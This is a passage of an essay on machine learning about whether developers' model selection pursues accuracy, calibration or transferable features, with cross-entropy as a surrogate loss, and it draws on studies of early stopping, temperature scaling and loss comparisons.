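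But the AUC, like accuracy, has no useful gradient, so the method replaces the count of wrongly ordered pairs with a smooth function whose sharpness depends on a temperature τ. Suppose the function divides the score difference by τ, and the positive example scores 0.2 higher than the negative one. The pair is correctly ordered, but it still counts as 12% wrong at τ = 0.1, and hardly at all at τ = 0.01. A person can compare a few finished models directly by their AUC, but a program that follows gradients needs a surrogate in the outer loop too, so the outer loop can have a small surplus of its own.

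### The case against

The wider process doesn't always select by accuracy. Bornschein and colleagues chose the learning rate for each network by its cross-entropy on held-out data. They first corrected the network's confidence by alternating ordinary training steps with steps that adjusted only a softmax temperature on the held-out examples. With this correction, held-out cross-entropy no longer rose sharply and was strongly correlated with the error rate. They add that their conclusions would also hold for error rates, so cross-entropy may have been a convenient stand-in for accuracy even here.

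The choice of validation criterion is ambiguous evidence. Apicella and colleagues found that no criterion was best in every case, and that accuracy could do worse when it was also used to decide when to stop training. A developer who wants only accuracy might therefore reasonably use validation loss to make that decision.

Other developers want good probabilities for their own sake. Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Early Stopping*, start from the fact that the expected value of a proper loss has two parts:

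loss = calibration error + refinement error.

The refinement error is the loss that would remain after the best possible relabelling of the model's stated probabilities. In the earlier example, where the model reports 98% but the true frequency is 90%, the loss of 0.41 consists of 0.33 refinement error and 0.08 calibration error.

The two parts of the loss usually reach their lowest points at different times during training, so the epoch with the lowest validation loss is best for neither. Berta and colleagues instead fit a temperature after every epoch and keep the network with the lowest validation loss after that correction. After training, they correct its probabilities. Across several architectures and types of data, this gave a lower test loss than choosing the epoch by uncorrected validation loss.

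People who work this way care about cross-entropy on new examples. Much like people who want accuracy, they lower the training loss only for as long as it helps. So even here, the wider process does not pursue the training loss, although the update loop does.

Another argument against accuracy is that the wider process has little control over what training produces. In their ImageNet experiments, Bornschein and colleagues tried three learning rates for each network and training set size, and each run took 50 epochs of 5,000 steps. Saving a copy after each epoch would give 150 copies to choose from, while each run makes 250,000 updates to millions of weights. Selection can only choose among the copies that the training loop produces, so if all 150 are overconfident, the most accurate one will be too.

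That is a good reason to expect the surplus to survive selection, but a weaker reason to deny that the selection has an aim. A few choices can determine the purpose of a process without determining many of its details, just as a customer who rejects every car without a working brake helps determine what the car is for.

Developers' habit of using plain cross-entropy may be a harder problem for the view that the wider process pursues accuracy. Plain cross-entropy had the lowest ImageNet accuracy of the nine losses that Kornblith and colleagues compared, yet it remains the usual choice. A process that pursued only accuracy would have dropped it. Developers probably keep it because gains of less than a percentage point aren't worth the effort of tuning an unfamiliar loss, and because they also want features they can reuse. If so, accuracy is one of several aims, and they don't pursue it very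 hard once it is good enough.

On balance, when people choose the stopping time and settings by validation accuracy, the wider process pursues accuracy and uses cross-entropy as a means. When the two diverge, the process responds, usually in favour of accuracy. When people select for probabilities, calibration or transfer, it pursues those instead. The evidence for each of these goals is the record of people's choices. The surplus is equally consistent with every goal, because the same update loop produces it whatever people want.

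### Changing the surrogate at equal accuracy

Suppose developers replace cross-entropy with another surrogate, and accuracy stays the same while the network changes in other ways. For the update loop, this is the kind of intervention Sober recommends. If only the loss has changed, the loss must have caused the difference. For example, Kornblith and colleagues varied only the temperature of the cosine loss in one comparison, and the features changed a great deal at almost equal accuracy. Such a swap confirms that the loop follows whichever loss it has.

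Replacing cross-entropy with another loss should change the side effects whether cross-entropy is the aim or only a means, so a change in side effects can't show what the wider process pursues. What the developers do next is more informative.

If developers are happy with either network, they were using cross-entropy as a means to accuracy. If they go back to cross-entropy because its features transfer better, they also want features that transfer. In the translation experiment, the model trained with label smoothing had a better BLEU score but worse held-out cross-entropy, so anyone who prefers that model values BLEU above cross-entropy. Low cross-entropy would be the aim only if a developer kept choosing it even when another loss gave better answers, better decisions and more useful features. A contestant in a forecasting competition scored by log loss might do that, but only for the loss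 on new cases.

Two networks with equal accuracy can also get different images right. If each is right on 77.6% of images, in the extreme case they could make their mistakes on entirely different images, so that exactly one of them is right on 44.8% of the total. A developer who refuses to swap one for the other may care about which images the network gets right, as a hospital would if one network missed mostly harmless conditions and the other missed cancers. Temperature scaling gives a cleaner comparison, because it changes the probabilities and leaves every answer the same. A developer who applies it must want something from the probabilities that accuracy doesn't measure.
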